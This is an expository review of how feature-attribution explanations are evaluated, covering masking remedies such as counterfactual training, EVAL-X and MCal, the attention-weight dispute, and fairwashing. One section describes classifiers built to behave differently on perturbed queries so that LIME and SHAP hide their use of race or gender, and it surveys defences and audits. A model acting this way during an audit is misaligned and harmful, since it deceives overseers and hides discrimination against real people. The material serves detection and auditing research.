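D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026), in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, ran this kind of comparison on detectors of unusual events in video. They describe each video as a graph of agents, actions and outcomes, remove part of the graph and regenerate the features the detector receives. When the generator was trained only to reconstruct videos, removing the chains that lead to outcomes lowered the detectors' AUROC by 4.2 to 6.8 percentage points, while removing random parts of the same size changed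 it by at most 1.5. After they also trained the generator to make the altered versions differ from the original, random removals lowered AUROC by 9.6 to 42.5 points. The generator had produced the contrast that the test was supposed to measure. FUD steers an already trained generator, but its anti-class term could create a contrast in a similar way.

FUD does not seem to favour its designers' own methods. Some of its designers had also developed the three attribution methods with the best insertion scores, but these ranked seventh, ninth and tenth of eleven under FUD.

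### Whether a filling can meet every requirement

A good filling has to resemble the model's training data, remove the evidence that the feature carried, and add no new evidence. Zhu and colleagues include realism and no new evidence for the class among their requirements, but not removal of the old evidence.

When features are fully redundant, no filling can meet all three requirements. In the earlier example, the model is f(a, b) = a, and b always equals a. The only familiar filling for a is its original value, which restores the evidence. Any other value creates a pair that never occurs.

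*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) proposes filling removed regions with knockoffs, which are artificial features that have the same correlations with the other features as the originals. Knockoffs have the same limit as other generated content. If features *a* and *b* are always equal, a knockoff of *a* must also equal *b*, so replacing *a* with it leaves the input unchanged.

When the dog only partly predicts the snow, other fillings are plausible, because some huskies stand on grass. A grass filling looks natural and removes the snow, but the grass may count as evidence for another breed. Averaging over snow and grass fillings in the proportions found with huskies adds no information beyond what the dog already implies, but it keeps most of the evidence from the snow.

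A tester can partly prevent the generator from restoring what was removed by removing redundant features together. Pham and colleagues suggest that input marginalization may work better on phrases than on single words, and BERT would find "hot air balloons" much harder to guess if all three words were missing. However, the result then applies only to the group as a whole. If the tester removes both the dog and the snow, the generator has little left to help it restore either, but the drop in output doesn't show which of them the classifier was using.

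## Making the model familiar with masked inputs

Generated fillings are meant to make a masked input resemble the model's training data. Another remedy is to keep the crude masks and train the model on inputs that contain them, such as texts full of mask tokens or photographs with black squares. This needs no generator to invent content for the gap. But the added training changes the model, so the test may judge an attribution against a model that nobody uses.

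### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues developed this remedy for text classifiers and called it counterfactual training. It treats each batch of training texts as follows:

1. Make a copy of every text.
2. For each copy, pick at random whether to keep 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.
3. Choose which tokens to keep at random, and remove the others with the same removal operator that the test will use.
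4. Give the copy the same label as the original.
5. Train on the originals and the copies together.

The masks are random because computing real attributions during training could take up to 1,000 times as many model runs. Hase and colleagues briefly tried real attributions, for example only in the last round of training. The resulting scores were sometimes close to those of ordinary classifiers, which suggests that masked texts were still unfamiliar.

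They first measured how much five removal operators disturb ordinary classifiers. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, one of sentence pairs and one of film reviews, with ten random seeds each. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in one of these ways:

- replacing them with a mask token
- blocking the model's attention to them, so that the other tokens cannot draw on them
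- deleting them and closing the gap
- replacing their embeddings with zeros
- averaging the output over a language model's suggestions for them

The first two did the least damage. With BERT on film reviews, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than mask tokens did, although both hide the same words.

Hase and colleagues applied counterfactual training to BERT on the sentence pairs, using every operator except the last, which was too slow. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between operators largely disappeared. The higher accuracy alone is weak evidence that the new classifiers had learned to treat each kind of gap simply as missing text, because they may instead have learned to use words that the old ones ignored. The agreement between operators is better evidence.

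The cost on ordinary texts was small. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and by 1.46 at most.

### Scores that become harder to optimise

Hase and colleagues then compared attribution methods on both kinds of classifier, using two common metrics. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's confidence when the test keeps only the highest-scoring features, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the test removes those features and keeps the rest, so higher is better. The table gives both metrics in percentage points for the sentence pairs, before and after counterfactual training.

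| Method | Sufficiency before | Sufficiency after | Comprehensiveness before | Comprehensiveness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 | 82.18 | 75.34 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 | 34.01 | 43.22 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 | 55.72 | 48.86 |
| Random search | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |

Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. For the ordinary classifier, it found sets that made the model slightly more confident than the whole text did. After counterfactual training, even the best sets it found left the model about 15 points less confident than the whole text did. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, random search's comprehensiveness score fell from 55.78 to 31.62 after this training.

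Hase and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary classifier's extreme responses to unfamiliar inputs, which a search can exploit. Comprehensiveness could also fall because a classifier trained on partly masked texts can use the remaining words when the most important ones are missing, so removing those has less effect on its prediction. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

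Although some scores got worse after counterfactual training, the sufficiency of integrated gradients improved on all five datasets in the main comparison. The ranking of methods also changed. Anchors, which searches for words that nearly always preserve the prediction, had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary classifier but worse after counterfactual training. Comparisons of attribution methods can therefore depend on both the replacement value and the model's familiarity with masks.

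The training masks do not quite match the test. They remove at least half of a text, while comprehensiveness also removes 5%, 10% and 20%. These lightly masked texts fall between the intact and heavily masked texts the classifier was trained on, so they are probably not very unfamiliar to it, but a wider range of training masks would have covered them.

### A separate evaluator

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, came to masked training from a different problem. Some attribution methods train two networks together, a selector that picks a few features of each input and a predictor that predicts the class from those features alone. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel per image.

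One pixel cannot hold that much information about a digit. The selector had access to the whole image, so it could identify the digit and encode the answer in the position of the pixel it picked, and the predictor had learned this code. Remove and retrain would not detect this, because the new network would train on the same selections and learn the same code.

The remedy of Jethani and colleagues, EVAL-X, trains a separate evaluator that never encounters the selector's choices during training. Each feature is visible with probability ½, whatever the input contains, and training maximises

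E[log q(y | the visible features)]

where q is the probability that the evaluator gives to the true label y. If training succeeds completely, q equals the true probability of the label given whatever is visible. With this evaluator, the accuracy of L2X's selections dropped from 96.0% to 11.4%, which is about as good as guessing among ten digits. Selections from REAL-X, a method Jethani and colleagues designed to avoid such codes, dropped only from 93.8% to 86.7%.

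The exact figure of 11.4% may be unreliable. A digit image has 784 pixels, so the training masks nearly always leave between 350 and 435 of them visible. An image with one visible pixel is far outside that range, so the evaluator may respond poorly to it. However, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models trained on each subset of features, and the evaluations were similar. The conclusion about L2X also seems safe, since the value of one pixel could not be enough to identify 96% of digits.

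Hase and colleagues object that an evaluator separate from the working classifier may not show whether an attribution is faithful to that classifier. EVAL-X measures how much the selected features reveal about the label, so it tests explanations of the data. It suits a doctor who wants to know which part of an X-ray indicates an enlarged heart, but it cannot show which part a hospital's existing software relies on.

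### Building masks into fine-tuning

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) avoid the need for a separate evaluator by training the working classifier itself on masked inputs. They fine-tune RoBERTa, which means they train this existing language model further for a particular task. They leave half of each batch unmasked. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. The model therefore trains on both lightly masked inputs, which counterfactual training skips, and nearly empty ones, which EVAL-X almost never produces.

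Across 16 datasets, performance on whole texts did not fall, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data. The larger version of RoBERTa sometimes failed to train properly on two artificial question-answering tasks.

They also checked whether the masks had become familiar, which earlier work had mostly assumed. In one check, they masked every token, which left only the length of the text. A classifier should then do at least as well as one that always gives the most common label. Classifiers with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while those with masked fine-tuning matched it.

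The other check is a statistical test on the network's internal activity. It measures whether the activity for a masked test text differs from the activity for randomly masked texts held back from training by more than chance would produce. The test is useful because an attribution picks out particular words, and a text without its most important words might still be out of distribution for a model fine-tuned only on random masking. Only the classifiers with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that passing such a test can't prove that an input is in distribution, only that the test found no evidence otherwise.

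With those checks done, they ran a deletion test. It masks the top 10% of the tokens, recomputes the attribution on what is left, masks another 10%, and so on. The score is the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking. A score of 100% means that the first step already did as much damage as masking the whole text. The results for film reviews were:

| Attribution | Using signed scores | Using absolute scores |
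|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 187.3% | – |
| Leave-one-out | 171.3% | 54.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 105.6% | 45.3% |
| Gradient times input | −12.2% | 23.5% |
| Gradient | – | 40.4% |

Signed scores can exceed 100% because they distinguish evidence for the prediction from evidence against it. Masking only the supporting words leaves evidence for the opposite label, so performance falls below its level on an empty text.

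Madsen and colleagues expected leave-one-out and beam search to do well because these methods rely on masking, which the classifier now supports. But both methods would have had an advantage anyway, because beam search directly searches for the order that scores best on the test and leave-one-out uses the same removal operator as the test. Madsen and colleagues did not run the same test on an ordinary classifier, since they consider the result invalid there, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the familiar masks contributed.

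Recomputing the attribution after each step also means that the test measures how well the method works when applied repeatedly. A new attribution can identify a word that matters only once its substitute has been removed. A good score therefore does not show that the single list of scores a user would normally read is reliable.

### Practising on exactly the masks in the test

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, make the training masks match the test exactly by keeping the test very simple. Their in-domain single-deletion score divides a photograph into a grid of 16 patches. It then takes four steps:

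1. Replace one patch with zeros and record the drop in the logit of the correct class.
2. Restore the patch and do the same for each of the other 15.
3. Add up the attribution scores inside each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and average it over all photographs.

Only 16 masks are possible, so the network can be trained on all of them. Hesse and colleagues fine-tune it on photographs, half of which have one random patch replaced by zeros. The position of the patch is independent of the picture and its label, so the mask cannot reveal the class the way it can in remove and retrain. They use the same fine-tuned network to test every attribution method.

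A rank correlation does not depend on how confident a network is, so unlike AOPC, it can be used to compare networks. Hesse and colleagues used it to evaluate 23 attribution methods and found that networks designed to be explainable had better attributions than standard ones.

Like any test that removes features one at a time, this simple test misses patches that can substitute for each other. It also automatically gives a perfect score to leave-one-out attribution that replaces the same patches with zeros. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) still used the test, applying it to three networks on more than 7,000 photographs each.

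*F-Fidelity* (2024) allows larger masks but caps how much the test may remove at once. It fine-tunes the model on random masks, and the cap keeps the test within the range of masks used in fine-tuning. To check the method, the paper degrades one attribution step by step with random changes. Each version should be less faithful than the one before, so the right order is known in advance. On images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests did.

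That is a useful check, because noise scatters a heat map, and scattered masks can lower a network's output faster than compact ones. A test affected by this could rank a noisy map above the original. However, the correct order is known only for versions of the same attribution, so the check does not establish that the test can correctly compare two methods with different kinds of faults.

### Leaving patches out

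Some networks need no extra training. A vision transformer cuts a photograph into patches, usually of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a token that includes the patch's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues remove a patch by dropping its token before those layers, without needing a replacement value.

To find out whether such a network would still benefit from training on masked images, they retrained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with a random half of the patches missing from the training images. The ResNet's predictions became much steadier under masking, and the deletion test could distinguish the ResNet's LIME scores from random ones, which it could not do before. The transformer behaved almost the same with and without this training. Testers can therefore use the original transformer and don't need to check whether a retrained copy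 resembles it.

Part of the benefit comes from the transformer itself. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead of dropping them, the transformer showed more missingness bias than it did with dropped patches, but still less than the ResNet.

Dropping tokens does not guarantee that the remaining input resembles the training data. A network trained only on images with 196 patches has never processed one with 40. Some experiments suggest that it can cope, but in others, models that could accept missing inputs were still biased by them. Sridhar and colleagues modified a vision transformer to ignore masked patches, which lowered missingness bias on one collection of medical images only from 0.170 to 0.150. On a table of medical data, a tree-based model's built-in handling of missing values roughly doubled the bias, from 0.102 to 0.213.

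### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

MCal, the linear correction with which Sridhar and colleagues reduced missingness bias, requires even less, because the network itself stays frozen. If masking lowered the score for "tumour" by 2 on every scan, for example, adding 2 back would undo the damage. MCal learns such a correction from pairs of whole and masked inputs by minimising

L(W, b) = E[CrossEntropy(W f(x′) + b, the class that f predicts for x)]

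where x is the whole input, x′ is a masked copy and f gives the class scores. Cross-entropy is low when the corrected scores give that class a high probability.

This loss is convex in W and b, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the quality of the fit does not depend on the starting point. This partly addresses the worry that masked outputs reflect the random seed, although the seed of the frozen network still matters. With m classes, the correction has m² + m parameters, which is 6 for two classes and about a million for 1,000. Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can overfit when there are many classes and few examples.

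They tested MCal on medical images, exam questions and tables, with a different type of model for each. It often reduced missingness bias more than retraining on masked inputs did, which is surprising because a whole network can learn any correction that a linear formula can. MCal probably did better because they fitted a separate correction for each masking rate, since masking 90% of an image shifts the scores more than masking 10%. A single correction for all rates usually did worse than retraining.

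The sufficiency of LIME and SHAP also improved on brain scans. Some improvement is expected, because the correction is trained to keep the model's original prediction on masked inputs, and sufficiency measures how well that prediction is kept. The scores may therefore have improved because the correction restored the original prediction more often, even if LIME and SHAP chose no better features.

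### When the tested model is not the one in use

Whether these remedies help depends on which model the test examines.

| Design | What practises on masks | Model that the test examines |
|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X | A new evaluator | The evaluator |
| In-domain single-deletion score, F-Fidelity | A copy of the model | The fine-tuned copy |
| Counterfactual training, masked fine-tuning | The classifier itself | The same classifier, if its owner deploys it |
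| Patch dropping | Nothing | The original model |
| MCal | A linear correction | The original model plus the correction |

Suppose someone fine-tunes a copy of the earlier model f(a, b) = a on masked inputs, using data in which b always equals a. The copy learns to use b when a is masked, because b still gives the right answer. The original and the copy give the same output on every unmasked input, but they respond differently to masks. At a = b = 1, replacing a with zero lowers the original's output from 1 to 0, while the copy's output stays at 1. Someone testing the copy would conclude that a does not matter, although it is the only feature the original uses.

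Conditional removal gives the same results, because a model that learns perfectly from randomly masked inputs predicts the probability of the label given the visible features. Masked training teaches a model to account for missing features itself, whereas an ordinary model needs a generator to fill them in. Like conditional removal, it can fail to show that a feature matters when that feature has close substitutes.

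Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could alter a model's behaviour, but argue that it hardly affects accuracy or the learned features. Fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.12% to 76.92% on whole photographs, and from 41.94% to 53.97% with the most damaging patches deleted. Some of the second rise must come from the black square now being familiar, and some may come from the network depending less on any one patch. If the latter part is large, fine-tuning has changed what the test measures. Similar accuracy on whole photographs cannot rule this out, since f and its copy also agree on all the real data despite being different models.

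The objection is strongest when an auditor examines a model already in use. Madsen and colleagues answer it by requiring that the deployed model be the one fine-tuned on masked inputs. The owner must then plan for explanations before deployment, which they consider a significant limitation. Even so, the result describes only how the model handles missing values. The fine-tuned model may still read feature a whenever both features are present, and so output 0 when a = 0 and b = 1. Deleting features one at a time would never reveal this.

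For an existing vision transformer, dropping patches avoids the objection entirely. MCal avoids most of it, because a correction that receives only the class scores cannot start using features that have no effect on them. In the example, once a is gone, the original model's output does not depend on b, so no correction of that output can recover b. But if a masked scan changes the tumour score too little to affect the original decision, a large enough weight in W can magnify that change enough to alter the decision.

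### Guessing when the evidence is gone

The other objection concerns the labels of the masked copies. Suppose the review "not good" has the label "negative". If the mask covers "not", the classifier learns from counterfactual training that a gap followed by "good" is negative. It seems to be learning an answer that the visible text does not support.

Hase and colleagues reply that a well-trained classifier will weigh up the evidence that is left. Suppose that 80% of the training texts that look like this after masking are positive and 20% are negative. If the classifier gives "positive" the probability p, its average loss on them is

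−0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.8. The single label was misleading, but the labels together teach the right degree of doubt. With every word masked, the best answer is simply the frequency of each class, which is why Madsen and colleagues' check on empty texts is informative.

This reply assumes that the classifier cannot recognise individual training texts. If only one review mentions a certain actor, the classifier can memorise that review's label and repeat it when everything but the name is masked. Small datasets make this more likely. Testing on masked texts held back from training would expose the problem, because the memorised names would not help there. Madsen and colleagues include masked copies in the data they use to decide when to stop training, which gives some protection.

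Even a perfectly trained evaluator makes a guess about masked inputs that depends on its training data. About half of the chest X-rays used by Jethani and colleagues were normal and half came from patients with enlarged hearts, so an evaluator with nothing visible should give each diagnosis a probability of about 0.5. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred has the condition, the right guess would be 0.01. The same attribution on the same X-ray would then show a larger drop, even though the evidence in the image had not changed.

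MCal replaces the true label with the model's own prediction for the whole input. This suits an explanation of the model better, because it preserves the model's mistakes. But the target is still the original prediction when the mask covers the tumour. The best correction would give the same kind of calibrated guess, and a linear formula may fall short of that. Low missingness bias does not show that the guesses are calibrated, since a model that keeps reporting tumours at the old rate after they are covered has a bias of zero.

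Small masks reduce the problem because most photographs with one of 16 patches missing still show enough of the object to justify the label. The in-domain single-deletion score therefore rarely requires the network to predict a label that the image no longer supports. The cap in F-Fidelity has a similar effect. Patch dropping needs no labels for masked inputs, but the transformer must still produce an answer when the object is gone, and its training doesn't determine how confident that answer should be.

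## Classifiers that behave differently on perturbed inputs

Missingness bias is accidental, but a classifier's owner can also deliberately make the classifier respond differently to altered inputs, so that explanations hide what its decisions on unaltered inputs depend on. Researchers call this fairwashing when it makes a discriminatory model look fair. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) compares this deception to the Dieselgate scandal, in which car software cut emissions only during official tests.

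### Biased decisions with harmless explanations

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a classifier can discriminate in its real decisions while LIME and SHAP explanations make it look unbiased. Both methods query a model on altered copies of a real case, and many of these copies are unlike anything in the data. The deception works because the classifier treats such unrealistic inputs differently from real ones.

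They used three datasets: COMPAS, with records of 6,172 defendants in Florida; Communities and Crime, with statistics on 1,994 US communities; and German Credit, with 1,000 loan applicants. For each dataset, they took a classifier that used only one sensitive feature and made versions of it designed to deceive LIME or SHAP. The table shows how often the explanation no longer ranked the sensitive feature first and, for the versions aimed at SHAP, how many decisions on real inputs stayed the same.

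| Dataset | Sensitive feature | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP | Real decisions unchanged (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built to deceive LIME left every decision on real inputs unchanged, but those built to deceive SHAP changed up to a quarter of the decisions the owner wanted to keep.

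Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results. *Rule of Thumb* (2026), a paper on another explanation method, reports ten experiments with deceptive classifiers, and LIME or SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first more than 5% of the time in only one of them. These experiments show that the deception works, but not how common it is. The classifiers of Slack and colleagues are also extreme, because a real lender's model is unlikely to use gender alone.

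### Training settles only part of a model

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain geometrically why so much deception is possible. Real data usually occupy a small part of the space of possible inputs, because features vary together. Training fixes a model's outputs only within that part. In directions that lead away from the data, the outputs can change without affecting training or test error.

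The gradient measures the classifier's response to changing one feature alone. Such a change usually leads away from the data, so the gradient depends heavily on how the classifier behaves there. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier with the same outputs on all real data and a gradient map close to the target. If the data vary in d directions and each input has D features, the mean squared error between the gradient map and the target is at most d/D, with scores scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. For 20 directions and 1,000 features, this bound is 0.02.

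In experiments, manipulated image classifiers produced heat maps in the shape of the number 42 for every picture, while their accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated model could control the heat maps from the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, so the problem extends to methods that never remove a feature.

Their simplest example is a bank whose model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. Suppose the data also include taxes, which always equal 40% of income. Then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, so adding any multiple of it to the model doesn't change any decisions. But it does change the weights on income and taxes, and a large enough multiple can make the weight on gender look negligible by comparison.

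### Why a deletion test confirms the false explanation

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for a real defendant because of race, but outputs the value of an irrelevant column, u, on altered inputs. LIME ranks u as important and race as unimportant. A deletion test that uses the same removal operator as LIME checks this ranking on the same kind of altered input.

If u is 1 for this defendant, replacing race leaves the output at 1, while setting u to 0 lowers it to 0, so the test confirms LIME's ranking. If u is 0, removing any feature lowers the output to 0, so race looks no more important than any other feature. The starting point is the only real input on a deletion curve, and the output at that one point isn't enough to tell which feature produced it.

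A sharp drop after removing a feature that should not matter is suspicious, but missingness bias can also cause one in a model not designed to deceive. Changing the perturbation operator sometimes helps detect deception. Slack and colleagues found that classifiers designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, although those designed to fool SHAP also fooled LIME to varying degrees. An auditor who keeps the operator secret therefore has a better chance of detecting a deceptive classifier, unless its owner has designed it to handle several operators.

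LIME's scores are meant to explain one defendant's prediction, and they are wrong about it because that prediction came from race. They are right about the altered copies that LIME queried, where the classifier does follow u. Someone who expects damaged records to reach the system may want to know that.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, argue that a model should be characterised mainly by its behaviour on realistic data, although Blöbaum and Minorics had earlier argued with Janzing for changing inputs freely. The later view seems right for an audit of discrimination, since the model can only harm real people.

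### Querying the model on realistic inputs

The obvious defence is to make the altered copies harder to recognise, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends keeping the queries close to the data. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tried this with three generators that learn the patterns in a table and produce new rows. They also trained the deceptive classifiers using the same generators, which makes the test much fairer.

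Two of the generators made LIME considerably harder to deceive on COMPAS and German Credit. The third made it easier, apparently because its settings were poor. None of the three helped LIME much on Communities and Crime. Many columns in that dataset are population shares that must add up to 1, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suspect that the deceptive classifiers learned such constraints but the generators did not. IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by direct sampling, was already fairly robust without a generator, and they recommend it for sensitive uses.

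This defence assumes that the auditor has good training data, and its proponents want the law to require owners to hand that data over. An owner willing to cheat in the audit might doctor the data too. The generators also changed LIME's scores considerably for honest models, but hardly changed those from SHAP and IME.

Conditional removal keeps the queries realistic but credits features the model doesn't use. Taufiq and colleagues showed this with deceptive classifiers whose harmless columns were correlated with race. On both COMPAS and Communities and Crime, conditional Shapley values ranked a harmless column first more often than race.

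They propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It draws the removed features interventionally but keeps only the draws that land in a region Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | (x_S, X_R) is in Z]

A larger Z brings the scores closer to ordinary interventional ones but also makes them easier to manipulate. The method needs a classifier to decide what belongs in Z, but otherwise takes little more computation than interventional sampling.

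In a simulation, the model used only x₁, which had a correlation of 0.85 with x₂. Conditional values ranked x₂ first for more than 30% of the points, compared with 4% for ManifoldShap. After the researchers changed how the model behaved on inputs away from the data, interventional values ranked x₂ first for more than half the points, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

ManifoldShap also ranked race first for most cases in COMPAS and Communities and Crime, and never ranked a harmless column first. But the test favoured the method, because the researchers used the same region Z to decide where the classifier would misbehave and where the method would query it. A real auditor would have to estimate the region's boundary, and the guarantee does not cover misbehaviour inside the region.

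The compromise also disappears when features are exact copies. In the earlier example, f(a, b) = a and b always equals a, so Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1). Keeping b = 1 leaves (1, 1) as the only permitted input, so a and b each get 0.25, as they do with conditional removal.

Anders and colleagues defend against this manipulation by projecting the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary. In the bank example, this gives weights of about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes, for both the original and the manipulated model. Gender is visible again, although taxes now get some weight that they did not have in the original model. The projected maps were still much more robust than ordinary ones when the researchers manipulated image classifiers specifically against them.

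The projection requires the model's gradients, which an auditor with access only to its answers doesn't have. It also requires estimating the directions at each input. For small colour pictures, this took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

### Checking how the model answers the queries

Another defence keeps the unrealistic queries and looks for signs that the model treats them differently. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compare each answer with the model's answers for the most similar real cases. The score for a query is

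d_other / (d_other + d_same)

where d_same is the distance to similar cases with the same answer and d_other is the distance to those with a different one. If the model labels a query "low risk", with d_same = 3 and d_other = 1, the score is 0.25. A low score means that the answer is surprising for a case of that kind.

Their detector, CAD-Detect, compares the scores for LIME's or SHAP's queries with those for real cases and flags a classifier if the gap exceeds a threshold. With SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 separated all the deceptive classifiers from the honest ones, but with LIME only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did. The honest COMPAS classifier had a gap of 0.11 with LIME, and the deceptive ones on Communities and Crime had 0.12, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 over ten trials. The researchers found these thresholds knowing which classifiers were deceptive. An auditor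 wouldn't know that, and could easily choose a wrong threshold when using LIME.

The honest classifiers were also simple rules based on one or two columns. A neural network with missingness bias might trigger the alarm even if its owner didn't intend to deceive anyone. Sridhar and colleagues say that deceptive models exploit the same weakness. An alarm is therefore a good reason to distrust the explanation, but only weak evidence that the owner meant to deceive.

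The CAD-Defend filter discards queries with surprising answers and draws replacements. On COMPAS, one measure of how well LIME ranked the features the model used fell from 0.31 to 0.10 under deception, and the filter restored it to 0.31. But the filter may also discard genuine answers that are surprising. On Communities and Crime, it lowered the same measure from 0.21 to 0.16 when there was no deception.

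Both tools need real cases for comparison, and these can be expensive to collect. Detection became stable after about 1,000 queries, and Carmichael and Scheirer advise sending them slowly so the owner does not become suspicious. They did not test a classifier that deceives only some of the time, which would be harder to detect.

### Combining methods

Chauhan and colleagues tried to make use of the different ways LIME and SHAP fail. As classifiers got better at recognising altered inputs, LIME withstood the mediocre ones but failed abruptly against better ones, while SHAP began to fail earlier and more gradually. Their method, SHLIME, multiplies the two scores for each feature. It began to fail at about the same point as LIME, but more gradually.

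Multiplying LIME and SHAP scores is an odd choice for an audit, because a feature gets zero if either method misses it. In one COMPAS example from Slack and colleagues, a deceptive classifier changed LIME's score for race from −0.42 to 0, so the product would be zero whatever SHAP's score was. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test SHLIME against a classifier designed to deceive the combination. *Rule of Thumb* reports that its method gave importance only to the sensitive feature, but the deceptive classifiers in that comparison were designed to fool LIME and SHAP.

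*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can observe a model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and does not inspect the model. It also cites a result that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions. The hardness result rules out an efficient method that works in every case, but it does not rule out detecting the crude deceptions in these experiments.

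### Auditing real decisions

An auditor can also compare real decisions between groups without using explanations. This comparison would have exposed the COMPAS classifier built to fool LIME, because the classifier still decided every real case by race.

The owner can respond by falsifying answers during the audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what they found. They also show how little falsification an audit may require. If the auditor compares the rates of favourable decisions in two groups, the owner must change at least

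(gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

answers to pass. With 400 cases split evenly and a gap 0.01 above the limit, that is two answers. If the auditor already knew the true answers to 20 randomly chosen cases, the chance of catching either change would be only about 10%.

Godinot and colleagues propose making the owner answer a much longer list of cases before the auditor chooses which ones to use in the audit. An encrypted retrieval method lets the auditor read the chosen answers without revealing which they are. They prove that the owner must then falsify substantially more answers to hide the same gap, which makes detection more likely. The procedure takes little computation and requires no changes to the model, but a regulator must have the power to impose it.

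Such an audit can rely entirely on real cases, so a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs cannot distort it. However, it measures only outcomes, not which features produced them. A model that uses race can have equal rates overall if other features offset the effect. A lender that must give an applicant reasons for a refusal still needs an attribution.

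## Erasure tests and the dispute over attention weights

Attributions usually take extra work, such as querying the model many times or computing gradients. Many text models already produce attention weights, which look like a ready-made attribution. In 2019, three papers disagreed about whether these weights explain a model's predictions. Much of the disagreement came from differences in what each paper erased or changed to test this.

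### What attention weights are

The models in the dispute process a text in three stages. An encoder turns each word into a list of numbers, its hidden state. An attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight. The weights are never negative and always add up to 1. Finally, the model takes the weighted average of the hidden states and computes a score for each class from it:

score = θ · (α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_T h_T)

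where hₜ is the hidden state at word t, αₜ is its attention weight, and θ is a list of learned coefficients.

It is easy to read the weights as importance scores. They cost nothing extra to compute, they make a neat heat map, and a word with a weight of 0.8 seems to supply 80% of what the classifier works from. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, list many papers that read them this way, and acknowledge that Wallace had done so too. (The Jain here is Sarthak Jain, who did not work on missingness bias.)

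Attention weights apply to the encoder's hidden states rather than to the words themselves. Most of the encoders in the dispute were BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read the text in both directions, so each hidden state can contain information from every other word. The position of "film" may get a large weight because the encoder has stored the meaning of "superb" there.

### Three ways to erase a word

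Because of this mixing, the result of an erasure test depends on where the tester erases a word. In the text "a superb film", for example, the three words might contribute 0, 4 and 0 towards a positive prediction. The encoder gives each position half its own content plus half the content of its neighbours, so all three hidden states equal 2. With attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is also 2. The table shows the result of erasing "superb" in different ways.

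| Operation | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word from the text | 0 | 2 |
| Replace it with a mask token whose content is 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Replace it with a mask token whose content is −2 | −1 | 3 |
| Set its attention weight to zero and rescale the others to add up to 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Set its attention weight to zero without rescaling | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Deleting the word shows that the prediction depends on it entirely. Masking it adds the mask token's own effect on the prediction. Zeroing its attention weight doesn't remove its content, because the neighbouring hidden states already contain it. The weight of 0.8 therefore points to the right word when judged by deletion, but to a word that makes no difference when judged by zeroing and rescaling.

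The last row shows another form of the out-of-distribution problem. The score falls to 0.4 only because the weights sum to 0.2, which never happened in training.

In transformer language models, the tester can also remove a word by blocking attention to it in every layer, which is one of the removal methods that Hase and colleagues compared. The word's content then never reaches the other positions, so the result should be closer to deleting the word than to zeroing an attention weight in the last layer.

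### Deleting words and rearranging the weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output. They tested both ideas on seven two-class text classification tasks, on question answering, and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

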